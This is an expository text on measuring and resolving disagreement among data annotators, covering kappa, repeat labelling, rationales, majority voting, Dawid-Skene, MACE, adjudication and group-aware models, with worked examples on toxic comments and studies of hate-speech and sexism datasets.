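The correction for chance makes kappa sensitive to how common each answer is. If 95 percent of pairs agree, kappa is 0.90 in a dataset where half the answers are "toxic" and 0.47 in one where 5 percent are. It therefore makes little sense to use the same pass mark for every dataset.

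A worse problem for diagnosis is that the formula uses only the number of people who chose each answer, not who they were. Kappa is 0.36 in all 500 tables that fit the soft labels, whether the same two people dissent on both comments 2 and 3 or a different pair dissents on each. The formula averages C's possible slip together with the dissent of D and E as a bloc.

A team that only tries to raise kappa may remove the wrong people. Removing C, who may have made a mistake, gives a kappa of 0.44 among the remaining four annotators. The team would get a higher kappa, 0.70 among the remaining three, by keeping C and removing D and E, who never contradicted each other.

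Comparing annotators two at a time makes the bloc visible again, because D and E agree on all five comments, while D and A agree on three and D and C on only two. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell to 39 percent in a round that introduced a new annotator. In pairwise comparisons, the newcomer stood out, finding stigma in 66.7 percent of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent. This shows who differed from whom but not who was right, since the newcomer may have misread the definition or may have noticed stigma that the other two had learned to overlook.

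In prescriptive annotation, a kappa of 0.36 indicates a fault, because a written rule is meant to lead everyone to the same answer. In descriptive annotation, it only measures how far people's judgements differ, and the team has no reason to try to raise it. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree because they misunderstand the concept in the same way, so a high kappa does not prove that the labels are good.

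### Asking the same person again

If the team shows comment 5 to C again after two weeks and C now answers "toxic", one of the two answers was probably a slip, though the team may need to ask a third time to tell which. If D and E repeat their answers to comments 2 and 3, carelessness probably doesn't explain those answers.

*Consistency is Key* used this design. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answer 74.2 percent of the time, while two different annotators agreed 66.7 percent of the time, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Annotators' inconsistency with themselves could therefore account for about three quarters of the disagreement between them. The gap was six points even for offensive language, where differences in values seem most likely.

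These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary dataset, because the researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed. All 16 workers were inconsistent, so a few careless ones don't explain the figures. The least consistent worker repeated 67.5 percent of their answers and the most consistent 81.5 percent.

The researchers had hoped that asking people to label the same items again would show why they disagreed. If people disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, the item should be a matter of opinion. If they also contradict themselves, it should be ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two experts classed each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classes were not significantly related to the pattern of answers. But the experts also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the experiment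 can't show whether the researchers' hypothesis was wrong or the experts' classes were unreliable.

Studies from 2026 report very different levels of consistency between annotators' first and repeated judgements, partly because they measure it differently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This is a lenient standard, and it has no equivalent for yes-or-no questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose which of two chatbot replies they would prefer to receive, and when asked again they chose the same reply in only 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test models.

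Even an expert can label the same text differently on different occasions. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly consistent (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (0.17 to 0.29). This is a case study of one person, but that person had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the inconsistency.

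The second round can also come too late, because people may have changed their minds in the meantime. *Consistency is Key* cites an experiment on matching words between translations in which consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from a week to a month. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a set of texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own old ones. Anyone who looked only at the second round would have seen good agreement and missed that both annotators had changed how they scored.

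There is also no obvious point at which inconsistency disqualifies an annotator. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously among annotators, with no gap between good ones and bad ones. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, avoids a cut-off by having each participant repeat 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and weighting their answers by their consistency. But this weighting would not penalise a spammer who answers "not toxic" to everything, because those answers are perfectly consistent.

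### Adding annotators and context

Another approach is to ask many more people to label the item. Suppose a comment is plainly harmless and each annotator mislabels it one time in ten. At least two of five annotators will then call it toxic about 8 percent of the time, which is often enough to produce a few such items in any large dataset. At least 20 of 50 will do so less than once in ten million times. If comment 2 still divides 50 annotators 40 to 60, independent mistakes at that rate cannot plausibly explain the split.

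Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, ran a more refined version of this test on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task used in ChaosNLI. They took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and showed each to 50 raters, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After removing unreliable raters and answers that raters had marked as making no sense, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

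They reasoned that if a pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single hump around that answer. A difficult pair would have a wider hump, but still only one. Two humps would mean two groups of people with different answers. For each pair they held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have several. They then checked which model gave the held-back ratings a higher probability. Testing on held-back ratings guards against mistaking a chance cluster for a second group, because a chance cluster wouldn't help to predict new ratings.

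Most pairs needed only one hump, but in 20 percent a second group had more than a fifth of the weight. For one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and for another, on whether a person who "confesses" something must be telling the truth. Averaging would give these pairs a value between the two groups that might not match anyone's reading.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree because they fill in missing context differently, and would agree if they saw more of the text. Using new material, they showed raters two words, two sentences containing those words, or a whole paragraph and a sentence. Disagreement rose with context, with the variance of the ratings going from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They acknowledge that tiredness from longer reading could explain some of the increase, but tiredness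 should widen a single hump rather than create a second. The advantage of the several-hump model also grew from words to sentences, though no further from sentences to paragraphs. They treat the result as exploratory, but it counts against assuming that more context will remove disagreement.

A split that persists as annotators are added may still be a shared mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task in which crowdworkers disagreed because many had difficulty imagining an alternative scenario. Typically only one of the labels was correct, so preserving the split would have kept the error in the dataset. Extra annotators rule out independent slips, but they can't reveal a shared mistake without some account of why people answered as they did. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed workers whose answers correlated poorly with everyone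 else's, which could also remove someone with a rare but considered view.

### Asking for reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked annotators to explain their labels and then to judge the explanations. Four annotators, three of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 inference items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and said whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgements, four for each explanation.

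The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it accepted their own explanation when they reread it. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On rereading, the annotator rejected that reason because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest.

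Annotators reaffirmed 1,712 of their explanations, or 89 percent. Counting each distinct label once per item, there were 878 labels before this check and 749 after it, so about 15 percent were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item. Mistakes and defensible differences were both common in this dataset, often on the same item.

Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the rejected labels, and to 0.69 when they kept only the labels whose explanations at least two of the other three annotators accepted. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, in a form that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that most common coefficients assume each annotator picks exactly one label. Some of the rise to 0.69 comes from the procedure itself, because discarding labels that most colleagues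 reject tends to leave labels on which people agree.

In a comparison relevant to majority voting, the researchers ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators per item had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors. A random selection would find 15, so the ranking did better than chance, but the annotators who gave the other 65 labels could explain them and later stood by them.

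The definition of an error may be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation about 5 or 6 cents that its own author had rejected, so someone may withdraw an answer that colleagues find reasonable. Seeing the others' explanations could also persuade a lone dissenter to give in, although anonymity reduces the pressure. The definition may miss errors when people defend a habit. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found lasting preferences among the same four annotators, one of whom chose "neutral" most often and "entailment" least often. Someone with such a preference will probably find the reasons for it convincing a month later.

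The procedure also takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item. Few teams could do this for a whole dataset, but many could do it for a few hundred disputed items. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* has since sorted written explanations by type of reasoning, which can also reveal when people give the same label for different reasons.

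A second round of annotation is useful only if later users of the dataset use its results. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) used only the first-round labels for part of a competition on predicting annotators' disagreement. Systems therefore earned credit for reproducing answers that the annotators themselves later rejected.

### Asking how sure people are

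Giving a confidence rating takes a few seconds, far less time than writing an explanation. Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, used a dataset in which 43 people rated the hatefulness of 90 German sentences about women from 1 to 7, and their own certainty from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how far each rating was from the average of everyone else's. They also rescaled both measures for each person, so that "confident" means more confident than usual for that annotator.

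| | Close to the others' average | Far from the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1,137 | 881 |
| Unsure | 775 | 570 |

They interpret ratings that differ from the average as differences of opinion if the annotator was confident, and as uncertainty, possibly including guesses, if the annotator was unsure. A sentence denying that the gender pay gap has to do with sexism received many unsure and divergent ratings. A sentence about women's tolerance of pain received ratings that were unsure but close together, and no agreement coefficient would detect that kind of doubt.

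Annotators were confident in about 61 percent of the ratings far from the average and 59 percent of those close to it. People who disagreed with the group were about as sure as people who agreed, so a team would be wrong to treat dissent as a sign of doubt here. Confidence therefore also provides information that the labels don't.

But a confidence rating records how sure an annotator feels, and someone who misreads a negation or misunderstands the instructions will still feel sure of the answer. The evidence also comes from a single dataset, because few others record confidence on such a fine scale.

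### When a consistent answer is wrong

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives an example of a mistake that most of these tests would miss. Two annotators each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, which it can. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, because they differ in medical knowledge. The second annotator therefore passes the repeat test. They may well also feel certain, and could give a sincere explanation and still accept it a month later. If enough people share the belief, recruiting more annotators will produce a stable second group that marks the claim as false.

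Colleagues' judgements of the explanation might reveal the error if the colleagues know more medicine. Otherwise the team needs evidence from outside the annotation, such as a reference work, a biopsy result or control items with established answers. Control items catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. Statistical models that estimate annotators' error rates don't remove the need for outside evidence, because they have to infer the right answer from the same labels.

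For comments 2 and 3, such evidence exists only if there is a written rule to check the answers against. Without one, the team can still find out whether D and E read the comments properly and whether they would give the same answers again.

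## Combining the answers into a single label

Even a team with a written rule can rarely check every disputed comment against it, so the team has to infer most of the right labels from the annotators' answers. Mathematically, the team has good reason to trust the majority answer if annotators make their mistakes independently. If some annotators are much better than others, the team can improve on the majority vote by estimating how reliable each one is.

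### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is compared with its members. His theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each person has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that people are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

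If five annotators are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

With 15 such annotators, the majority would be right 95 percent of the time, and with 25, 98 percent. The team gets better labels than any one annotator could supply, without knowing a single correct answer. But if annotators are right only 40 percent of the time, the majority vote of five annotators is right 32 percent of the time, and adding more annotators makes the labels worse.

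Under the theorem's assumptions, people can disagree often even when every item has a right answer, so frequent disagreement doesn't support the common objection to merging that no right answer exists. Five independent annotators who are each right 70 percent of the time would split 3–2 on 44 percent of items and be unanimous on only 17 percent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet about 61 percent of the panels have at least two advisers on each side. So the 3–2 votes on comments 2 and 3 don't prove that the annotators hold different views.

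Labels decided by a close vote are less reliable than the 84 percent average. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a label backed by a 3–2 vote has only a 70 percent chance of being right, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving the evidence of a single vote. The chance is 93 percent after a 4–1 vote and 99 percent after a unanimous one. A team that merges labels by voting should therefore store the margin with each label.

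### When annotators share a viewpoint

The independence assumption fails when annotators share a viewpoint. Even if they work alone, their answers will be correlated if the same things influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such influences, including shared evidence, language and concepts, and conditions such as noise or heat. Annotators usually read the same instructions, and many may be unfamiliar with the same slang.

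Suppose that D and E always give the same answer, and that this answer is right 70 percent of the time, independently of A, B and C. If D and E are right, the majority is right as long as at least one of the other three is. If D and E are wrong, all three of the others have to be right. The probability of a correct majority is

0.7 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.78,

which is exactly what three independent annotators would achieve. The team has paid for five opinions and gained no more than it would have from three. If all five shared one viewpoint completely, the majority would be right 70 percent of the time, like any one of them.

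Adding annotators improves the majority label only so far if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose annotators are right 80 percent of the time on ordinary comments but only 30 percent of the time on the fifth of comments that use unfamiliar slang. Their average accuracy is still 70 percent, but a majority of five is now right on 79 percent of comments. Somewhat larger panels do a little better, but none reaches 81 percent, and accuracy falls back towards 80 percent as panels grow further, because a very large panel is almost certain to mislabel the slang comments. All five annotators would be wrong on 3.4 percent of comments, about 14 times as often as if their errors were independent. Sasahara and colleagues warn of the same problem with AI advisers that make similar errors, since users can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

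The theorem still doesn't apply if the slang comments are treated separately. Annotators' mistakes are independent within that set, but the annotators are usually wrong there, so the assumption of competence fails instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because assumptions about the circumstances that make independence plausible tend to make competence implausible.

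The theorem doesn't apply at all to a question without a right answer, such as whether people personally find comment 2 toxic.

### Dawid and Skene's method

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. To weight them properly, the team needs to know how often each is wrong, which it can't measure directly without the right answers. Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates and the right answers together.

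They described each annotator with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the annotator gives each answer to items with each true label. If the majority labels in the table of five comments are correct, D's counts are as follows.

| | D answers "toxic" | D answers "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (1 and 5) | 2 | 0 |
| Comments that are not toxic (2, 3 and 4) | 2 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives D's estimated rates. D finds every toxic comment but also calls two thirds of the others toxic. A single accuracy figure of 60 percent would not show this. The matrix also shows that "not toxic" from D is strong evidence, because D rarely gives that answer, and that "toxic" is weak evidence.

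Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which using the matrices reverses the majority vote. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two mistakenly choose category 1 in 40 and 30 percent of the cases where the truth is category 2. The third mistakenly chooses category 2 in only 10 percent of the cases where the truth is category 1. Category 2 is also four times as common. The probability of category 1 is therefore 0.11, and it would be only 0.34 even if the categories were equally common.

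The model's *likelihood* is the probability of all the observed answers, given a set of confusion matrices and the share of items that are toxic, written π. For one comment it is

π × (product of the annotators' probabilities of giving their answers if the comment is toxic) + (1 − π) × (the same product if it is not toxic).

Multiplying these values over all comments gives the likelihood of the dataset. The products are valid only if annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, which is Condorcet's independence assumption in another form. The aim is to find the matrices and the value of π that make the likelihood as large as possible. Dawid and Skene did this with the EM algorithm, short for expectation–maximisation, which starts from a first guess, such as the shares of votes, and then alternates between two steps:

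1. Treat the current confusion matrices and π as correct, and calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate the confusion matrices and π. An item that is 90 percent likely to be toxic counts as nine tenths of a toxic item and one tenth of a harmless one.

The program repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that three annotators can be enough for this to work, provided their answers carry some information about the truth. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no answers, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. The model's seven unknowns are π and two error rates for each annotator. Two annotators would give only three numbers for five unknowns. The team also needs far more than five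 comments to measure the frequencies well.

### One round on the five comments

The small table can still show how the calculation works if each annotator has a single accuracy instead of a full matrix. If the majority labels are the first guess, A and B match all five, C matches four, and D and E match three. An accuracy of 5/5 would mean that A can never be wrong, so A's answer alone would decide the label of every comment. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the EM algorithm often produces implausible probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The usual fix is smoothing, which adds a few imaginary answers. With one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch for each annotator, the accuracies become 6/7, 6/7, 5/7, 4/7 and 4/7.

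Suppose also that toxic and harmless comments are equally common. On comment 2, A, B and C answered "not toxic" and D and E answered "toxic". The probability of these answers is

- if the comment is toxic: 1/7 × 1/7 × 2/7 × 4/7 × 4/7 = 32/16,807;
- if it is not toxic: 6/7 × 6/7 × 5/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 1,620/16,807.

The probability that comment 2 is toxic is therefore 32 / (32 + 1,620), or about 2 percent, even though 40 percent of the annotators called it toxic. If all five annotators had been 70 percent accurate, the probability would have been 30 percent. Comment 3 has the same answers and therefore the same probability as comment 2, while comment 5 gets 96 percent. After further rounds, the probability for comment 2 settles at about 2.5 percent. Using full confusion matrices with the same kind of smoothing gives about 9 percent in the first round, so the simplification affects the exact figure,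 but comment 2 is still labelled not toxic.

D and E lose so heavily because they agreed with each other and disagreed with the other annotators on comments 2 and 3. The calculation treats those answers as errors, which lowers D and E's accuracy and in turn gives the same answers less weight. It cannot distinguish a stricter idea of toxicity from carelessness.

The result also depends on the first guess. If the team starts from the labels that D and E gave, the smoothed accuracies are 4/7 for A and B, 3/7 for C, and 6/7 for D and E. Comment 2 is then 96 percent likely to be toxic, which settles at about 94 percent after further rounds. Both results are self-consistent, and the 25 answers are only about twice as probable under the first set of accuracies as under the second. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* notes that the algorithm may not reach the best fit. Teams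 can run it from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, but a better fit doesn't prove that A, B and C are right about toxicity.

The answers even contain a hint that the model is wrong. D and E agreed on all five comments, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time if they were independent, as the model assumes, and each had an accuracy of 4/7.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied this problem in panels of language models, which often make the same mistakes because they share training data and designs. In one example with three judges, a method using the correct error rates for each judge gave one label a probability near 1 when a correct calculation favoured the other. They also proved that such methods can keep mislabelling a fixed share of items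 however many judges are added, even when each judge does better than chance. Their own model includes a term for every pair of annotators, so it can give less weight to votes that tend to occur together. It outperformed the older methods on three real datasets, but it needs many more answers than a simple vote because the number of pairs grows quickly, with five annotators forming ten.

When its assumptions hold, Dawid and Skene's method can do much better than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators who made independent errors, with three to seven votes per item. The method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote. Its lead fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed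 positive items more often than they raised false alarms. Confusion matrices are well suited to such lopsided errors. But the simulation guaranteed known true labels and independent errors, and a real team can't be sure of either.

Other versions of the model address some of its weaknesses. GLAD accounts for the difficulty of each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time when β is 1, but only 55 percent when it is 0.1. An error on a hard item therefore lowers an annotator's estimated ability less than an error on an easy one. Another version, which Pullin and colleagues describe, pulls each annotator's error rates towards those of the whole group, which helps when individuals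 have labelled only a few items.

### MACE

With five possible labels, a confusion matrix has 20 separate error rates for each annotator. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced a simpler model, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), to deal with people on Mechanical Turk who gave quick answers without regard to the question in order to earn more. In this model, an annotator either tries on an item and gives the true label, or spams and picks a label by personal habit, such as always choosing the first on the list, whatever the item is. With five labels, this takes only five numbers per annotator, one for how often the person tries and four for the habit.

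Hovy and colleagues fitted the model with the EM algorithm from 100 random starting points. They also made a version that favours extreme estimates, reasoning that people either care about the task or don't. They tested both versions on three of Snow and colleagues' tasks, for which experts' labels exist. In every task, the second version's estimate of how often an annotator tried had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items that annotator got right. The correlation was 0.73 to 0.81 for an annotator's average agreement with the others.

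MACE improved the labels themselves less. Compared with a majority vote, it raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 0.93 to 0.94 on judging the order of events, and it matched the vote's 0.99 on the meaning of "president". Voting already worked well on these tasks because they had about ten answers per item and most annotators were good. In simulations with many spammers, MACE needed far fewer good annotators than a majority vote to find the right labels.

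MACE can also leave out the items with the least certain labels. Dropping the least certain tenth raised accuracy to 0.96 and 0.97 on the first two tasks. This helps a team that prefers a smaller, cleaner dataset, but the dropped items may include those on which people differ for good reasons. A team that has control items with known answers can give those answers to MACE, and even a few improve the results.

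MACE cannot represent a careful annotator who applies an unusual standard. If the majority labels are treated as the truth, D's answers fit someone who tries a third of the time and otherwise writes "toxic" without reading the comment. A team that blocked annotators on this basis could lose D and E, who may have read every comment closely.

### Expert adjudication

In adjudication, experts settle disputed items, usually by looking at them again and often by discussing them. This can work better than any vote-counting method when one person has noticed something the others missed.

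Suppose three radiologists read 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a small tumour. Each radiologist spots a given tumour 40 percent of the time and wrongly flags a healthy scan 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote finds about 18 of the 50 tumours, because each radiologist misses more tumours than they find. But at least one radiologist spots about 39 of them, and can point to the tumour in a discussion. The radiologists disagree on about 171 scans, of which 36 have a tumour and 135 are healthy. If they discuss these scans and decide all of them correctly, they find about 39 tumours, including the 3 that all of them spotted at first. This is more than twice as many as the vote finds. They still miss the other 11, because none of them spotted those tumours and so those scans are not discussed.

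The benefit depends on the panel being persuaded by the evidence on the scan, not by its most senior member. The radiologists should therefore record their readings before they talk, so that the team can later see who changed their mind. Reviewing a random sample of the unanimous scans would also help estimate how many tumours everyone missed. If the experts can't meet, the team can fit a reliability model to their separate readings, as Pullin and colleagues do with dentists' assessments of teeth and anaesthetists' assessments of patients' health.

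For comment 2, adjudication makes sense if the adjudicator knows the written rule and can explain how it applies. Without a rule, the adjudicator only adds a sixth opinion and gives it more weight than the other five.

### One answer for each group

Dawid and Skene's model and MACE both assume that each item has one true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead gives each item one true label per group of annotators, so the true label for younger annotators, for example, can differ from the one for older annotators. As in MACE, annotators give the true label when they try, in this case their own group's, and follow a personal habit when they spam. The model takes the answers and each annotator's group, and estimates the group labels and how often each annotator tries.

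Nobody can observe the true opinions behind real labels, so Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on synthetic data. They simulated 150 annotators, with 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the two groups held opposite opinions, from none to all. They also made annotators answer at random up to a quarter of the time on average. Each item received five labels, so each annotator gave about 17 on average.

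As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two related methods still recovered the majority's opinions. They inevitably got more of the minority's wrong, because one label can't match two opposite opinions. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of how often each annotator tried had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rates, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A team using MACE could therefore mistake competent annotators who disagreed for poor ones.

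The test favoured NUTMEG because the researchers generated the data much as the model assumes and told it which group each annotator belonged to. Even so, it overestimated disagreement when the groups agreed on almost everything. Small groups were also a problem. If a fifth of the annotators belong to the minority, about a third of items with five randomly assigned labels get none from that group (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). NUTMEG can fill such gaps using other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers, but the result is a guess about what the missing group would have said. In a further simulation, five labels per item were enough to recover a group's opinions with 92 percent accuracy if it made up 30 percent of the annotators, but a group that made up 10 percent needed more than 15. Assigning annotators so that every group labels every item is cheaper than hiring more people at random.

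In the table of five comments, suppose A, B and C form one group and D and E the other. The first group's labels are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the second group's are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Together they match 24 of the 25 answers, compared with 20 for a single majority vote. D and E no longer count as unreliable, and the only remaining mismatch is C's answer to comment 5, which may really have been a slip.

But this grouping comes from looking at the answers first, which makes the result look better than it is. To use NUTMEG, the team has to define the groups beforehand, usually from information such as age or gender. If the team had instead put A, B and D in one group and C and E in the other, the group labels would match only 20 answers, no more than the single vote. The team also can't use the number of matches to decide how many groups to have, because five groups of one person would match all 25. Ivey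 and colleagues suggest that teams could find groups by clustering annotators who answer alike, but they didn't test this.

The model also still assumes a single truth within each group, so a younger annotator who sincerely disagrees with other younger annotators still looks like a spammer. Xu and Jurgens caution that group membership doesn't reliably predict an individual's answers. In Ivey and colleagues' tests on real ratings, labels from NUTMEG led to better predictions of how groups judge politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They attribute the offensiveness result to ratings that differed for reasons other than the annotators' gender, age, race or education.

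### Choosing a method

Majority vote is good enough when the question has a right answer and annotators are about equally reliable and tend to make different mistakes. It is also safer when each annotator has labelled only a few items, because there is too little data to estimate each person's error rates. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that merging labels for training tends to help when annotators make few errors or there are many labels per item. On one set of image labels with few errors, they found no significant difference between a majority vote and a weighted vote fitted by EM.

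Dawid and Skene's method is worth the extra work when the same annotators label many of the same items and some of them consistently favour one answer. MACE suits cheap crowdsourced labels, where spam is the main concern, and tasks with many possible labels. Before the team relies on either method, it needs testing on control items and a check for pairs of annotators who agree more often than expected from their estimated accuracies. Neither method is suitable for preparing soft labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that a model with one true label per item removes the spread of answers needed for training on soft labels.

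Adjudication is best kept for items where a mistake would have serious consequences and an expert can show the others why an answer is wrong. NUTMEG is the right choice if the team has reason to expect particular groups to differ, has enough annotators in each group, and can use several labels per item. The team still has to decide which group's label a moderation system should follow.

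## What a single label leaves out

A team that stores only one label per comment loses four kinds of information: how close the vote was, who was outvoted, whether each annotator applied a consistent standard, and whether the outvoted answers reflect a shared view or random mistakes. The five comments include an example of each.

| Information lost | In the five comments | What the team would have to store |
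|---|---|---|
| How contested the item was | Comments 2 and 4 both get 0, after votes of 3–2 and 5–0 | Soft labels and the number of annotators |
| Who disagreed | D and E lose the vote on comments 2 and 3, and C loses it on comment 5 | Annotator-level labels |
| Each annotator's own standard | D and E treat comments 2 and 3 alike | Annotator-level labels, with many items per annotator |
| Whether dissent is a shared view or random error | D and E may share a view, while C may have slipped | Annotator-level labels, plus repeated items or background information |

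### Close votes and model errors

Close votes are common in datasets about offensive language. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels predicted the majority label for 80 percent of the test posts where the annotators all agreed, but for only 58 percent of the rest.

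In *What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga looked more closely at where such errors fall. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each comment's dialect judge whether it was sexist. The annotators split 2–1 on 34.1 percent of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested two small language models that they had trained on the majority labels, along with GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model given only a definition of sexism and some examples. The three models' answers differed from the majority label on 30 to 45 percent of the split comments and 9 to 23 percent of the unanimous ones.

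After a 2–1 vote, an annotator picked at random from the three contradicts the majority label a third of the time, so on contested comments the models did about as badly as a person would. The labels on these comments aren't necessarily arbitrary, because a contested comment may have a right answer that people and models both tend to miss. Four smaller models designed for Arabic didn't follow the pattern on the Egyptian comments. They called so many harmless comments sexist that they made about as many errors on unanimous items as on contested ones, or more.

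The votes also show that models with similar overall scores can make different errors. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and the better of the two small models 0.77 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the sexist and non-sexist classes. GPT-5.6 Terra was most often wrong on comments that one annotator had called sexist, flagging more than half of them, while the small models were most often wrong on comments that two had called sexist, missing 31 to 56 percent.

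Majority labels alone don't show whether any annotator agreed with a model's error. Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors by hand. In 19 of them, a model had flagged a derogatory generalisation about women as sexist when the majority had labelled it not sexist, and in 14 of those 19, one annotator had also called it sexist. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that both small models had classified correctly, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those not sexist.

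### How well the vote represents each annotator

Every annotator is outvoted on some items, but a few may be outvoted far more often than others. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured this in three datasets covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same items using Cohen's kappa, which is related to Fleiss' kappa but measures agreement between two sets of labels.

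For joy, the majority labels matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, agreement with the majority labels, measured by kappa, was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

Kappa tends to be lower for rare labels, so an annotator with a low score may still match the majority on most posts. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who was careless or misunderstood the task would also score low.

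They then checked whether the vote represented some social groups worse than others, using the sentiment dataset because it recorded annotators' backgrounds. Average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

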